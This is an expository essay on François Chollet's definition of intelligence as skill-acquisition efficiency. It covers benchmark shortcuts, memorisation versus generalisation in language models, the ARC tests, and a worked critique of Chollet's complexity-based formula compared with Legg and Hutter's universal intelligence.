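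Texture, which Chollet cited in 2019 as an example of a shortcut, now needs qualifying as an example, but his more general point still holds. ResNet-50 with basic training classified 95.4% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.9% for people and 93.1% for the same network with modern training. A developer choosing between the two networks by that score would have picked the one that did much worse on shuffled tiles. The comparison somewhat favours the basic network, because the researchers chose most of the images from those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Even so, it shows that systems with similar scores can do a task in very different ways.

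### Do critics just move the goalposts?

The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics would say "that's not thinking", a pattern known as the AI effect. Chollet also quotes Reed, who observed that people would call him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, yet they stop calling a machine intelligent once they know how it works.

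Chollet replies that those who make these complaints judge machines as if they were human. A human champion's skill is evidence of the champion's ability to learn, whereas Deep Blue's skill is evidence of its builders' ability. In his view, those who complain confuse the process of intelligence with what that process has produced.

This is a good answer to Reed. On Chollet's criterion, we could understand every detail of a machine and still call it intelligent, provided it could learn many new tasks. But McCorduck's complaint is partly about history, and that part has some force. If many people believed chess required the full range of human reason, they had to change their minds about chess once a machine had won without it.

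It is reasonable to replace a test after finding a way to pass it without intelligence. But if critics may always look for a reason to reject a test after a machine passes it, no machine can ever satisfy them, so they should state in advance what would. Chollet does this in outline by accepting the ability to learn a broad range of tasks as evidence of intelligence, although others have since complained that ARC's own standard changes after the fact.

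### If a system can do everything useful

People who just want work done may not care whether a high score shows intelligence. They could argue that a system that performed every useful task well would need no other qualification.

Chollet accepts optimising for performance on a specific task when the task as originally specified is all that anyone wants, as with a machine meant only to play chess. But nobody can specify in advance everything a household robot should do, so he wants the developers of such systems to optimise for flexibility directly.

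Whether this answers the objection depends on what "every useful task" means. If it means every task on a list drawn up today, the system could be enormously valuable. But when a customer needed something not on the list, developers might have to start work again, and the existing scores would not show how much work that would take. If the phrase also covers useful tasks nobody has thought of yet, the system would have to learn them as they arose. It would then fall under Chollet's own exception, and he would call it intelligent.

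The distinction matters much more for a job that keeps changing than for one that stays the same for years. By Chollet's argument, if a machine took over the human engineer's role and worked out how to do one unfamiliar task after another, the intelligence would be the machine's, because it would be carrying out the process itself.

### Why adding more tasks does not solve the problem

A large set of tasks might seem safer than a single task if developers can prepare for one too easily. Newell similarly proposed that psychologists build one program to perform many different experimental tasks, or to take a whole standard intelligence test. He insisted that a single system take in the instructions for each experimental task as well as carry it out, which rules out a bundle of separate programs.

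Chollet objects to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, because developers still know every task. If a benchmark has ten known tasks, ten specialised programs and a switch to select the right one could score as well as a system that had learnt all ten through some general ability.

The tasks in a collection may also have shortcuts. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that seemed to have learnt to reason, but did no better than chance once researchers removed superficial correlations from the data.

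Psychologists use sets of tasks to measure general ability in people. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this pattern. But if people had practised the questions, high scores on many tests could simply reflect a lot of preparation.

Chollet is right that high scores on a collection of known tasks cannot prove general ability, but he could have given more weight to the number and variety of the tasks. Preparing separately for a hundred varied tasks is much harder than preparing for one, so a high score on all of them is better evidence of breadth, especially if the developers used a single system and did not adjust it for each task. We would still need to know how they prepared to interpret the score.

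A high score is better evidence of intelligence when the tasks are hidden beforehand. Chollet thought more highly of the Animal-AI Olympics and the video-game contest GVGAI than of benchmarks with known tasks, because both competitions tested systems on tasks or games they had not seen before.

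## Why more training data can raise a score without widening generalisation

Developers can get a high score even on a task they do not know how to solve, if the training data includes something close to every situation in the test. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table, which stores situations and the right response to each. Such a table learns from data and can become excellent at a task, but it generalises no further after a billion examples than after a thousand.

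### A table that catches a ball

In a hypothetical video game, a ball falls diagonally across the screen and the player slides a paddle along the bottom to catch it. Three features describe any moment of play: the ball's horizontal position, its height, and the paddle's position. If ten values of each feature are enough to determine the right move, there are 10³ = 1,000 situations, and the developers can find the best move in each by trial and error and store it.

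During play, the table looks up the stored situation nearest to the current one and copies its move. Write xᵢ for the i-th stored situation, aᵢ for the move stored with it, and D for a measure of the distance between two situations. The response to a new situation x is then

a(x) = aⱼ, where j is the value of i that makes D(x, xᵢ) smallest.

The table gives a ball 42% of the way across the screen the same response as a stored ball at 40%, so it can handle positions it doesn't contain. This is local generalisation. Each stored case supplies the right move within a certain distance of itself, and further cases fill the gaps between these neighbourhoods without enlarging any of them. As Chollet points out, how far the table can generalise depends only on how it measures similarity, which more data doesn't change.

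The number of cases the table needs grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten values for each of d features, it needs 10^d cases, which is 1,000 for three features and ten billion for ten. Doubling the precision on every feature multiplies the total by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten features. But the developers of a video game can generate as many cases as they like, and Chollet concludes that a table would be enough to "solve" any task with an unlimited supply of cases.

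If the rules changed so that the player lost a point for touching the ball, the table would still steer the paddle under the ball and lose a point nearly every time. A person who had learnt to catch the ball could start dodging it at once, because knowing where it will land helps with both. The table contains only moves, without separate information about the ball's path and the aim of the game.

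The developers could deal with this change by recording the current rule as a fourth feature, which would double the table to 2,000 cases. If they foresaw 20 rules that might each be on or off, they would need 1,000 × 2²⁰ cases, or about a billion. The table would then handle every combination of those 20 rules but fail on a twenty-first that required different moves. The added data would turn some changes into known unknowns but would not help with the rest.

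### Are deep networks tables of this kind?

A single example such as the table is enough to prove that training data can raise skill without widening generalisation, because the claim is only about what is possible. In 2019 Chollet also made a stronger claim about the deep-learning systems of the time, which he called "conceptually similar" to such a table. He thought they could reach any level of skill at any task, but only with a dense sample of the situations involved, which nobody can collect for many valuable tasks. He cited a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a network to learn to drive by imitating correct examples. However, he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly.

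The comparison has a weakness, because the table's measure of similarity is fixed, whereas a deep network learns which features of its input matter. For example, training on images with the textures of random paintings made ResNet-50 rely far more on shape. The network then treated two pictures of cats with different textures as more alike, so the training data had changed its equivalent of D. The bold claim therefore depends on whether the similarities a network learns remain useful far from its training examples.

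Networks also succeed on tasks where memorising examples would rarely work. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) reanalyses an experiment on 400 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC. For each puzzle, researchers trained a separate transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on up to a million examples. The networks solved an average of 77.7% of examples in the category that Ingram and Merritt considered best suited to transformers, and 51.9% in the least suited. A 30 × 30 grid with ten colours has 10⁹⁰⁰ possible patterns, and an answer counts only if every square is right. Copying the answer to the most similar stored grid would therefore rarely work, so most of these networks must have learnt something about the rule.

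One network solved nothing after training on a million examples of a puzzle about packing shapes. Ingram and Merritt take this as proof that the limit lies in the architecture and that more data would not help. One puzzle is weak evidence for that, and their broader claim that standard transformers persistently fail on ARC predates the near-perfect scores of 2026. But the result does show that training on many examples of a task doesn't guarantee even skill at that task.

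### What OpenAI Five had practised

Chollet offered OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, as a real example of skill gained through data. It trained on 45,000 years of play, or about 1.4 trillion seconds. Storing one situation per second would have given it enough cases to fill a table of 12 features with ten values each, which has 10¹² combinations. But Dota 2 has five characters on each side, and recording only the health and two map coordinates of each takes 30 features, or 10³⁰ combinations. The system could not have played well without generalising between situations in some way.

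Five did not need to cover all those combinations in training, because skilled players never create most of them. It learnt by playing against copies of itself, so its experience was mostly of situations that arise between opponents who play as it did. The members of the public who learnt to beat it reliably probably played differently.

Losing to an unfamiliar strategy is weak evidence that Five worked like a lookup table, since human champions sometimes lose that way too. Losing repeatedly to the same strategies is stronger evidence, because a human champion would look for an answer before the next match. In *How to Train Your OpenAI Five* (2019), OpenAI reported expanding the pool from 16 characters to as many as 25. After several weeks of training, Five played the new characters at about the 95th percentile of human players, but not at professional level. Five could therefore extend its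 skill, but only with much more practice. Its record supports Chollet's view that it did not adapt to new opponents as people do, but does not show that deep learning in general has the same limit.

### New questions for language models

Language models cannot generate the world's text as a game generates positions, but they are trained on so much of it that their scores may also reflect the amount of training data rather than broader generalisation. A model might answer a test question by recalling the answer, or by recalling a method for that type of question and putting in the new numbers. These two possibilities require different checks, which researchers have usually run on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K.

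In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcast host Patel put a question from GSM8K to Chollet. A class has 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel noted that models got about 95% on such problems. Chollet called GSM8K a "memorization benchmark", meaning that a model could find a stored template, fill in the values and run it.

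In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models were recalling questions from the GSM8K benchmark. They had people write a new test, GSM1k, and matched it to GSM8K on measures such as number of steps and human solve rate. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new test, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to show larger gaps. The leading models showed little or no gap. Recall had inflated some scores, but it could not account for the models' general success at school arithmetic.

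*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and fell when only the numbers changed. A model applying the right template should have had little trouble with new numbers, apart from harder arithmetic, so the drop suggests that the models relied on details of the original questions. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

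In the 2025 study *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues made two edits to each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A simple edit left the original method of solution intact, while a hard edit changed the problem so that the method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the hard edits, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. The team found models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still suited the problem, though some of the drop may also reflect harder problems. Yet o1-mini still solved most of the altered problems, which it would not have done if it had only chosen from a fixed set of methods based on how each problem looked.

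Even a newly written test question can have duplicates in the training data, in Spiesberger and colleagues' functional sense, that share hardly any words with it. A new school problem about apples may have thousands of such duplicates about other things. This argument is weaker for difficult contests that set new problems each year. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) cite AI systems' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and their perfect score at that year's ICPC, a university programming contest. They attribute these results to reasoning that depends on extensive knowledge of the field, not to recall. Such reasoning is already very different from the table Chollet described in 2019.

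### When variety teaches a general method

Testing a model on rewritten questions shows how it behaves, but not what data it learnt from. Researchers who build their own training data can test more directly whether training on many tasks helps a network learn new ones. They usually study in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

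Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. Each task was a hidden list of numbers, w. The transformer saw several inputs x with their outputs,

y = w · x + noise,

and had to predict the output for another input. Here w · x means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The researchers varied how many different values of w appeared in training, then tested the model on values that had not.

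They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first works like a table of the training tasks, averaging them and giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples and works even for values of w that were not in the training tasks. With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor. Above a threshold of roughly 2¹⁴ (16,000) tasks in the main set-up, it moved towards ridge regression and could handle new tasks nearly as well.

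Given more varied tasks, the same kind of network acquired a method that also worked on tasks outside its training set. This is strong evidence that more data can do more than add entries to a lookup table. But the new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones, and all were linear. By Chollet's standards this is still local generalisation, but across tasks rather than situations.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) relaxed part of that limit in *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?* They drew the training values of w from only one region of the possible range. When the region was small, the transformer learnt a solution that worked only there, but when it was large enough, the solution worked across the whole range. More varied training values had let the model generalise beyond its training distribution, though again only to other linear tasks.

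Many examples of a few tasks may not have this effect. Ingram and Merritt trained a small transformer on computer-generated examples of 400 ARC puzzles, then tested it on different puzzles written by people. Training raised the share of individual squares it coloured correctly from 71.6% to 89.5%, but it solved almost none of the new puzzles, getting the whole grid right only 0.34% of the time. The model had just 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the result is weak evidence about how a large model would do.

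### The scaling reply

Results like those of Raventós and colleagues made many researchers optimistic. If varied data can push a small network from memorisation to a general method, then training a huge network on most of the world's text might produce methods general enough to count as intelligence. Patel argued this to Chollet at length.

He noted that models "get to see everything" and asked why, if every useful task were in the training data, it should matter whether a model could handle others. Chollet answered that nobody can train a system on everything it will meet, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing. Many insects live well by fixed programs written in their genes, but in his view humans evolved intelligence because their environment was too unpredictable for such programs.

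Patel also argued that larger models were becoming better learners. He cited Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers after Google gave it a grammar book and dictionary. The language was absent from the model's training data. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from that vast training data.

If any success on a new task can be put down to an unseen template, as that reply suggests, then no success counts against the theory. Chollet's example of the Caesar cipher is a better test. The cipher replaces each letter with the one n places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine. Someone who knows the method finds every shift about equally easy, so failures at the rare shifts would suggest that the models had stored particular cases. Those failures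 would disappear if a model learnt the general rule, so the prediction can be tested.

Under questioning, Chollet backed away from much of the comparison between models and a table. He agreed that bigger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more reusable building blocks. He also agreed that models generalise to some degree, since they have too few parameters to store everything separately and must compress what they learn into shared pieces. A table with a fixed measure of similarity does neither. When Patel suggested that models were at the early end of a spectrum leading to human intelligence, Chollet said "I think so."

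Chollet still thought there was a limit to how far deep networks could generalise. He described a deep network as a very large curve fitted to data, which can only generalise locally. GPT-4, he said, had more skills than its predecessors but "the same degree of generalization". His main disagreement with Patel was over whether scale would change this. Patel expected the general methods that networks learn to become broader with scale, until they included a method for learning anything, while Chollet expected them to stay within the range of the data unless researchers added a different process. The regression experiments support Patel's view of what variety can do within a family of tasks, but they cannot show what happens outside it.

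### Stored programs and search

By 2024 Chollet was describing language models as collections of stored programs, meaning reusable procedures encoded in a network's weights. He distinguished two things that people call reasoning. He thought models were good at fetching a stored program and running it on new values, as with the question about the class of 30, but very poor at building a new program on the spot from pieces of others when no stored one was suitable.

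Chollet wanted to build new programs by combining deep learning with program search, in which a computer tries different sequences of simple operations until one fits the examples. Search needs very little data, because a program that fits one or two examples may already be the right one. But the number of possible programs grows very quickly as they get longer. A neural network could suggest which ones to try, much as a chess player's intuition picks out a few promising moves. Patel replied that believers in scaling also expected to add some form of deliberate reasoning to their models and thought it would be fairly straightforward, but Chollet called it the hard part.

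Within months OpenAI had released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering. ARC Prize wrote that a model making a single pass can only reapply memorised programs, whereas a chain of thought lets it combine their parts. ARC Prize considered this technique limited too. o3 followed in December 2024 and brought the clearest change in Chollet's view. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called it a genuine breakthrough that could adapt to tasks it had never seen, whereas older models could only "memorize, fetch, apply". He supposed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought and used another model to judge them, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

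Six months earlier, Chollet had told Patel that if a language model reached 80% on ARC without training designed to anticipate the test, the field would "quite possibly" be on the way to AGI. o3 reached that score, but OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt but denied that it was AGI. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted him in January 2025 as saying that passing the first ARC test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed rather little about how intelligent the system was.

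Chollet remained unconvinced by scaling. He argued that bigger versions of GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results, and he credited the new design instead. The abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expected the field to turn to systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, much as programmers do.

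### Reasoning that depends on knowledge

By January 2026 Chollet had again revised his view of AI's limits. He and his colleagues compare the invention of chain-of-thought reasoning in importance to that of the transformer. They think AI can now reliably automate a field if the pretraining data cover the necessary knowledge and the answers can be checked. But they say models can still adapt to tasks somewhat outside their knowledge only if that knowledge covers the wider field, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way.

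The contrast with people seems overdrawn. Chollet himself told Patel that effective reasoning needs memory, and expert chess players depend on tens of thousands of familiar patterns. Still, people can start on an unfamiliar puzzle with little relevant knowledge, so they may differ from models in degree. To measure that difference, researchers would have to estimate how much a model knows about a field before testing its reasoning there. If they instead infer from success that the model knew the field well and from failure that it didn't, the theory will fit any result.

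*ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can now apply the lookup-table strategy to whole tasks. They ask a model to invent tasks of a certain type, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can yield millions of tasks, enough that a test of the same type requires little or no adaptation. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not, with the first two ARC tests. It calls current models "bound to task-specific training", though the training now covers chains of reasoning for the tasks instead of the tasks' literal data.

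The same procedure weakens one of Chollet's earlier reservations. In December 2024 he wrote that o3 relied on chains of thought that people had produced and labelled, and could not teach itself as AlphaZero had taught itself board games. But where a program can check the answers, a model can now generate much of its own training data. The model may still need data that covers a field densely, but people no longer have to supply all of it.

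Chollet's expectations about how AI will affect work have also changed. In 2024 he told Patel that an employer who replaced a programmer with a language model would notice "probably on the first day". *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, says that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. This is partly consistent with his earlier position, because he had always said that memorisation could automate almost anything that did not change. But he had also given programming as an example of a job full of novelty, and he now has to explain how systems tied to their training do so much of it.

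Chollet still distinguishes wide training from generality. In 2026, critics objected that better software around the models would raise their scores on ARC's games. According to The Decoder, he answered that general intelligence means facing any new task and solving it independently, which is different from being trained specifically for a wide range of tasks.

Chollet's best evidence that adaptation during the test made the difference is a comparison between models. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the base models of March 2026, which answer without extended reasoning, still did poorly on the first ARC puzzles, although they had far more training data than their predecessors. Reasoning models score close to the maximum on the same puzzles. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking at test time, because developers also give reasoning models extra training on successful chains of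 thought. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same trained model different amounts of time to reason on tasks unlike those in its extra training.

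## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

To tell whether a model adapted to a task or already knew how to do it, evaluators need to account for what it knew beforehand. Chollet proposed a way to do this in the second part of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Efficiency depends on the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with), its experience (the relevant new information it receives while learning) and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. ARC Prize still uses this definition, and describes AGI as a system that "can match the learning efficiency of humans".

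Chollet also wrote the definition as a formula. Nobody can calculate its exact value for a real system, but working through it shows consequences that are hard to see in the verbal definition.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's formal sense, a task presents situations and scores the responses. In chess, a situation is a position on the board and a response is a move. The task also gives feedback, which may be late or incomplete. A player who loses a game learns that some move was bad but not which one.

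In Chollet's formalism, an intelligent system is whatever does the learning. It produces skill programs, which are fixed procedures that take a situation and return a response. When developers train a neural network to play a game, the intelligent system is the training algorithm and its current state, and the skill program is the network they freeze at the end. The formalism therefore includes Chollet's distinction between an engineer and the engineer's program.

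At each training step, the task presents a situation, the system's current skill program responds, the task returns feedback, and the system updates its state. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback a curriculum. It depends on the learner as well as the task, because the learner's responses affect which situations it sees next. When training ends, the system produces a final skill program and takes no part in the evaluation. That program's skill is the average score it would get over all possible evaluation runs. The program solves the task if its skill reaches a threshold, θ, which the evaluator chooses.

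Real tests rarely separate learning from evaluation neatly, since a person taking a test keeps learning. Chollet treats the separation as a conceptual device. In his terms, a model that adapts while it works on a puzzle is still in training, and the puzzle's worked examples are part of its curriculum.

### Counting knowledge in bits

To compare amounts of knowledge, Chollet uses a measure from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string s of 0s and 1s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Many authors call this Kolmogorov complexity and write K(s). Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can print by repeating one instruction. A long string of random coin tosses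 almost certainly has no such program, and the shortest way to output it is more or less to write it out in full.

The relative complexity H(s₁ | s₂) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ given s₂ as input. This length is close to zero if s₂ contains everything needed to construct s₁, and about H(s₁) if s₂ is irrelevant. Computers store programs as strings too, so relative complexity can also measure how much one program helps in writing another.

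### How far the solution lies from the simplest rule

Write Sol for the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation, TrainSol for the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training situations, and IS₀ for the intelligent system before training. The generalisation difficulty of the task for that system is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol).

GD is the fraction of the successful program that somebody would still have to supply if they already had the untrained system and the simplest rule that fits the training situations. It is zero if that rule also succeeds in evaluation, and close to 1 if the rule and the untrained system are almost no help. Chollet first gives a version that leaves out the untrained system (IS₀) and measures only system-centric generalisation. Adding IS₀ makes the measure developer-aware, because anything the developers built into the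 system no longer counts as difficulty.

Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution "explained", but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained. He must have meant the formula, since he also writes that a task has zero difficulty if the simplest training rule is good enough in evaluation.

He illustrates the idea with three labelled points on a line: −0.75 is False, 0.15 is True and −0.1 is True. Suppose a learner trains on −0.75 and 0.15 and has to label −0.1. One of the shortest programs that fit the training points is "x is greater than 0", which wrongly labels −0.1 False. A longer program could store both training points and copy the label of the nearer one. It would label −0.1 True, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from 0.15 and 0.65 away from −0.75.

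With two training points, the longer program puts the boundary halfway between them, so it gives the same answers as the rule "x is greater than −0.3", which is hardly longer than the rule that failed. Storing the points lets the learner move the boundary when more arrive, which the short rule doesn't contain enough information to do. Chollet argues that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, because the shortest rule that fits past data leaves out any information not needed to fit it.

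The example shows only that the shortest rule can fail. If the correct label for −0.1 had been False, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a preference for simple rules works well on many real data sets. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) recommends choosing the "weakest" rule that fits, meaning the one that rules out the least, whatever its length. In experiments on binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing the simplest rule. That supports Chollet's point, though binary arithmetic is a narrow field.

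Legg and Hutter, by contrast, treat a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. An intelligent person who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. By Chollet's formula, the question has a generalisation difficulty of roughly zero, because the shortest rule for the first four numbers also gives the expected fifth.

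Under Chollet's formula, a system gets no credit for solving a puzzle if the shortest rule that fits the examples is also the right one. This is awkward for Chollet, since many puzzles in intelligence tests have the simplest pattern as their intended answer, and some of his own may too. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes a system for ARC puzzles that uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression of the data. Chollet also allows evaluators to measure how hard it is to generalise from one set of tasks to another. By that measure, a collection of puzzles with simple but dissimilar rules can still be difficult for a system that has practised on other puzzles.

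### Priors, experience and the full formula

A system's priors are the fraction of the solution that the untrained system already supplies:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).

Only knowledge relevant to a task counts towards a system's priors for that task. Adding an encyclopaedia of botany to a chess learner would barely change its priors for chess.

Chollet measures experience step by step. Write ISₜ for the system at step t and dataₜ for the situation, response and feedback at that step. The experience at step t is

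Eₜ = H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ),

which is how much the new data could reduce the missing part of the solution if the system used them perfectly. Adding up all the steps and dividing by H(Sol) gives the total experience, E. Noise adds nothing to E. Repetition adds nothing either, once the system has absorbed the information. Chollet compares a fast learner that absorbs what it needs in ten steps with a slow one that needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum. The last 90 steps count as experience only for the slow learner, because only the slow learner still had something to gain from them.

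The contribution of one task to a system's intelligence is

ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD / (P + E),

and the system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over all the tasks in the chosen scope. Here ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, θ is the skill threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability that the system receives curriculum C. The sum covers only the curricula that lead the system to a solution, so a system that learns the task only half the time loses half its credit.

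GD, P and E all have H(Sol) as their denominator, so it cancels. For a single curriculum, the ratio is the number of bits of the solution that TrainSol and IS₀ leave out, divided by the number of relevant bits the system got from its priors and experience.

### Three learners

Suppose three learners each face one task with ω · θ = 1. Each goes through a single curriculum and ends with the shortest solution.

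| Learner | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A's developers built in nine-tenths of the solution. B started with a fifth of it and learnt the rest. C did the same as B, but then forgot the whole solution, including the part it had started with, and relearnt it. That brought its experience to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. All three are equally skilled at the end, so a benchmark that measured only skill would give them the same score.

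A could not have scored much better on this task. Extra input never makes the shortest program longer, apart from a small overhead, so H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) is at most H(Sol | IS₀). Dividing both by H(Sol) gives

GD ≤ 1 − P.

With priors of 0.9, A could therefore not have a generalisation difficulty above 0.1, whatever its curriculum.

There is also a lower limit on P + E. If a learner updates itself deterministically, its new state follows from its old state and the new data. The new state therefore can't contain more information about the solution than those two did together:

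H(Sol | ISₜ₊₁) ≥ H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ), approximately.

The experience at each step is then at least as large as the fall in H(Sol | IS) from that step to the next. Over the whole curriculum, total experience is at least as large as the fall from start to finish. As a fraction of H(Sol), the missing information is 1 − P at the start and about zero at the end, when the learner can output the solution. So E is at least about 1 − P, and P + E is at least about 1. (The approximation ignores a small constant at each step, which could add up over a very long curriculum. A learner that makes random choices could also do better by luck.)

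A more efficient learner of this kind needs less information only up to a point, because it has to get the whole solution from somewhere. P + E is exactly 1 for both A and B, so B's score is ten times A's entirely because its GD is higher. C's score is half of B's entirely because C wasted experience. The missing half of B's solution must have been in its training data, among the details that the simplest rule discarded.

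A's low score therefore shows that A had little left to learn on this task, not that A is a poor learner. A might do better than B on a task for which neither had much preparation. This is a good reason to follow Chollet's advice and compare systems that start with similar priors.

### Can anyone calculate it?

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) discusses Chollet's paper through an imagined conversation with a former student. Gurevich likes the paper but finds its formalism unconvincing. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and the value of generalisation difficulty (GD) depends on which programming language we use to measure the length of programs.

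Chollet mentions this dependence but treats it as minor. A program in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a translator, so the two languages' values for H(s) differ by at most a constant, whatever s is. Gurevich objects that the constant can be as large as we like, and that GD is a ratio. Suppose its numerator is 1 bit and its denominator 100 bits, so that GD is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every program, GD becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or nearly 1.

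Nobody would choose such a language, but a much smaller constant can also change the results when solutions are short. Suppose the solution in the example above takes 100 bits, so that A's score is 5/100 and B's is 50/100. A language that adds 50 bits to every program increases both numerators by 50. The denominators stay at 100 because they are differences between program lengths, so the extra bits cancel. A's score becomes 0.55 and B's becomes 1, which makes B's score less than twice A's instead of ten times. The constant matters less for solutions that take millions of bits, but the small puzzles that researchers want to use to test reasoning usually have short solutions.

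Another problem is that no program can calculate H(s) for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Gurevich adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of H. Compressing s gives an upper limit on H(s), but GD divides one complexity by another, and a ratio of two upper limits may be too high or too low.

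Gurevich concludes that the theory can still serve Chollet as motivation and inspiration. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends uncomputable quantities more firmly, as ideals that real measurements approach. *Universal Intelligence* similarly compares intelligence with randomness, which has an exact mathematical definition although no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random. Treating uncomputable quantities as ideals is a reasonable answer to uncomputability, but it doesn't help with the choice of language, because measurements can only approach a definite value and GD has one only after somebody has picked the language.

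### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent, π, by the reward it can earn in every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all environments μ in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

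Both measures would give Deep Blue a low score, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one, because that learner can earn some reward in a huge number of environments.

Chollet's measure counts priors against a system, while Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, counts only the system's rewards. If developers could write good strategies for thousands of simple environments into an agent, its Υ would rise with each one, but Chollet would credit the developers rather than the agent. Υ does reward fast learning indirectly, because an agent in an unfamiliar environment earns little until it has worked out what to do.

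They also wanted a measure that did not depend on human interests, and described theirs as "in no way anthropocentric". Program lengths determine how much each task counts, so nobody has to decide which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that program lengths depend on the language, but expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that the choice can matter so much that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but those that take 100 or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score.

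Chollet's task values, ω, are subjective too, but he chooses them openly, so an evaluator who disagrees with them can substitute others. It is much harder to see which tasks a particular universal language favours.

### Why Chollet measures against people

Chollet considers only tasks within human experience, as in his answer to the No Free Lunch theorem, and gives high values to those that matter to people. He rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds because he thinks intelligence always has a scope. Choosing a human scope also lets researchers compare machines with people.

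The paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects this frame of reference. It continues the argument between Yann LeCun, one of its authors, and Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is very good at chess compared with other people but poor compared with an ordinary chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues want definitions of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They say Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, since no finite system can do well in every computable environment. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he treats human intelligence as the model of generality while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense.

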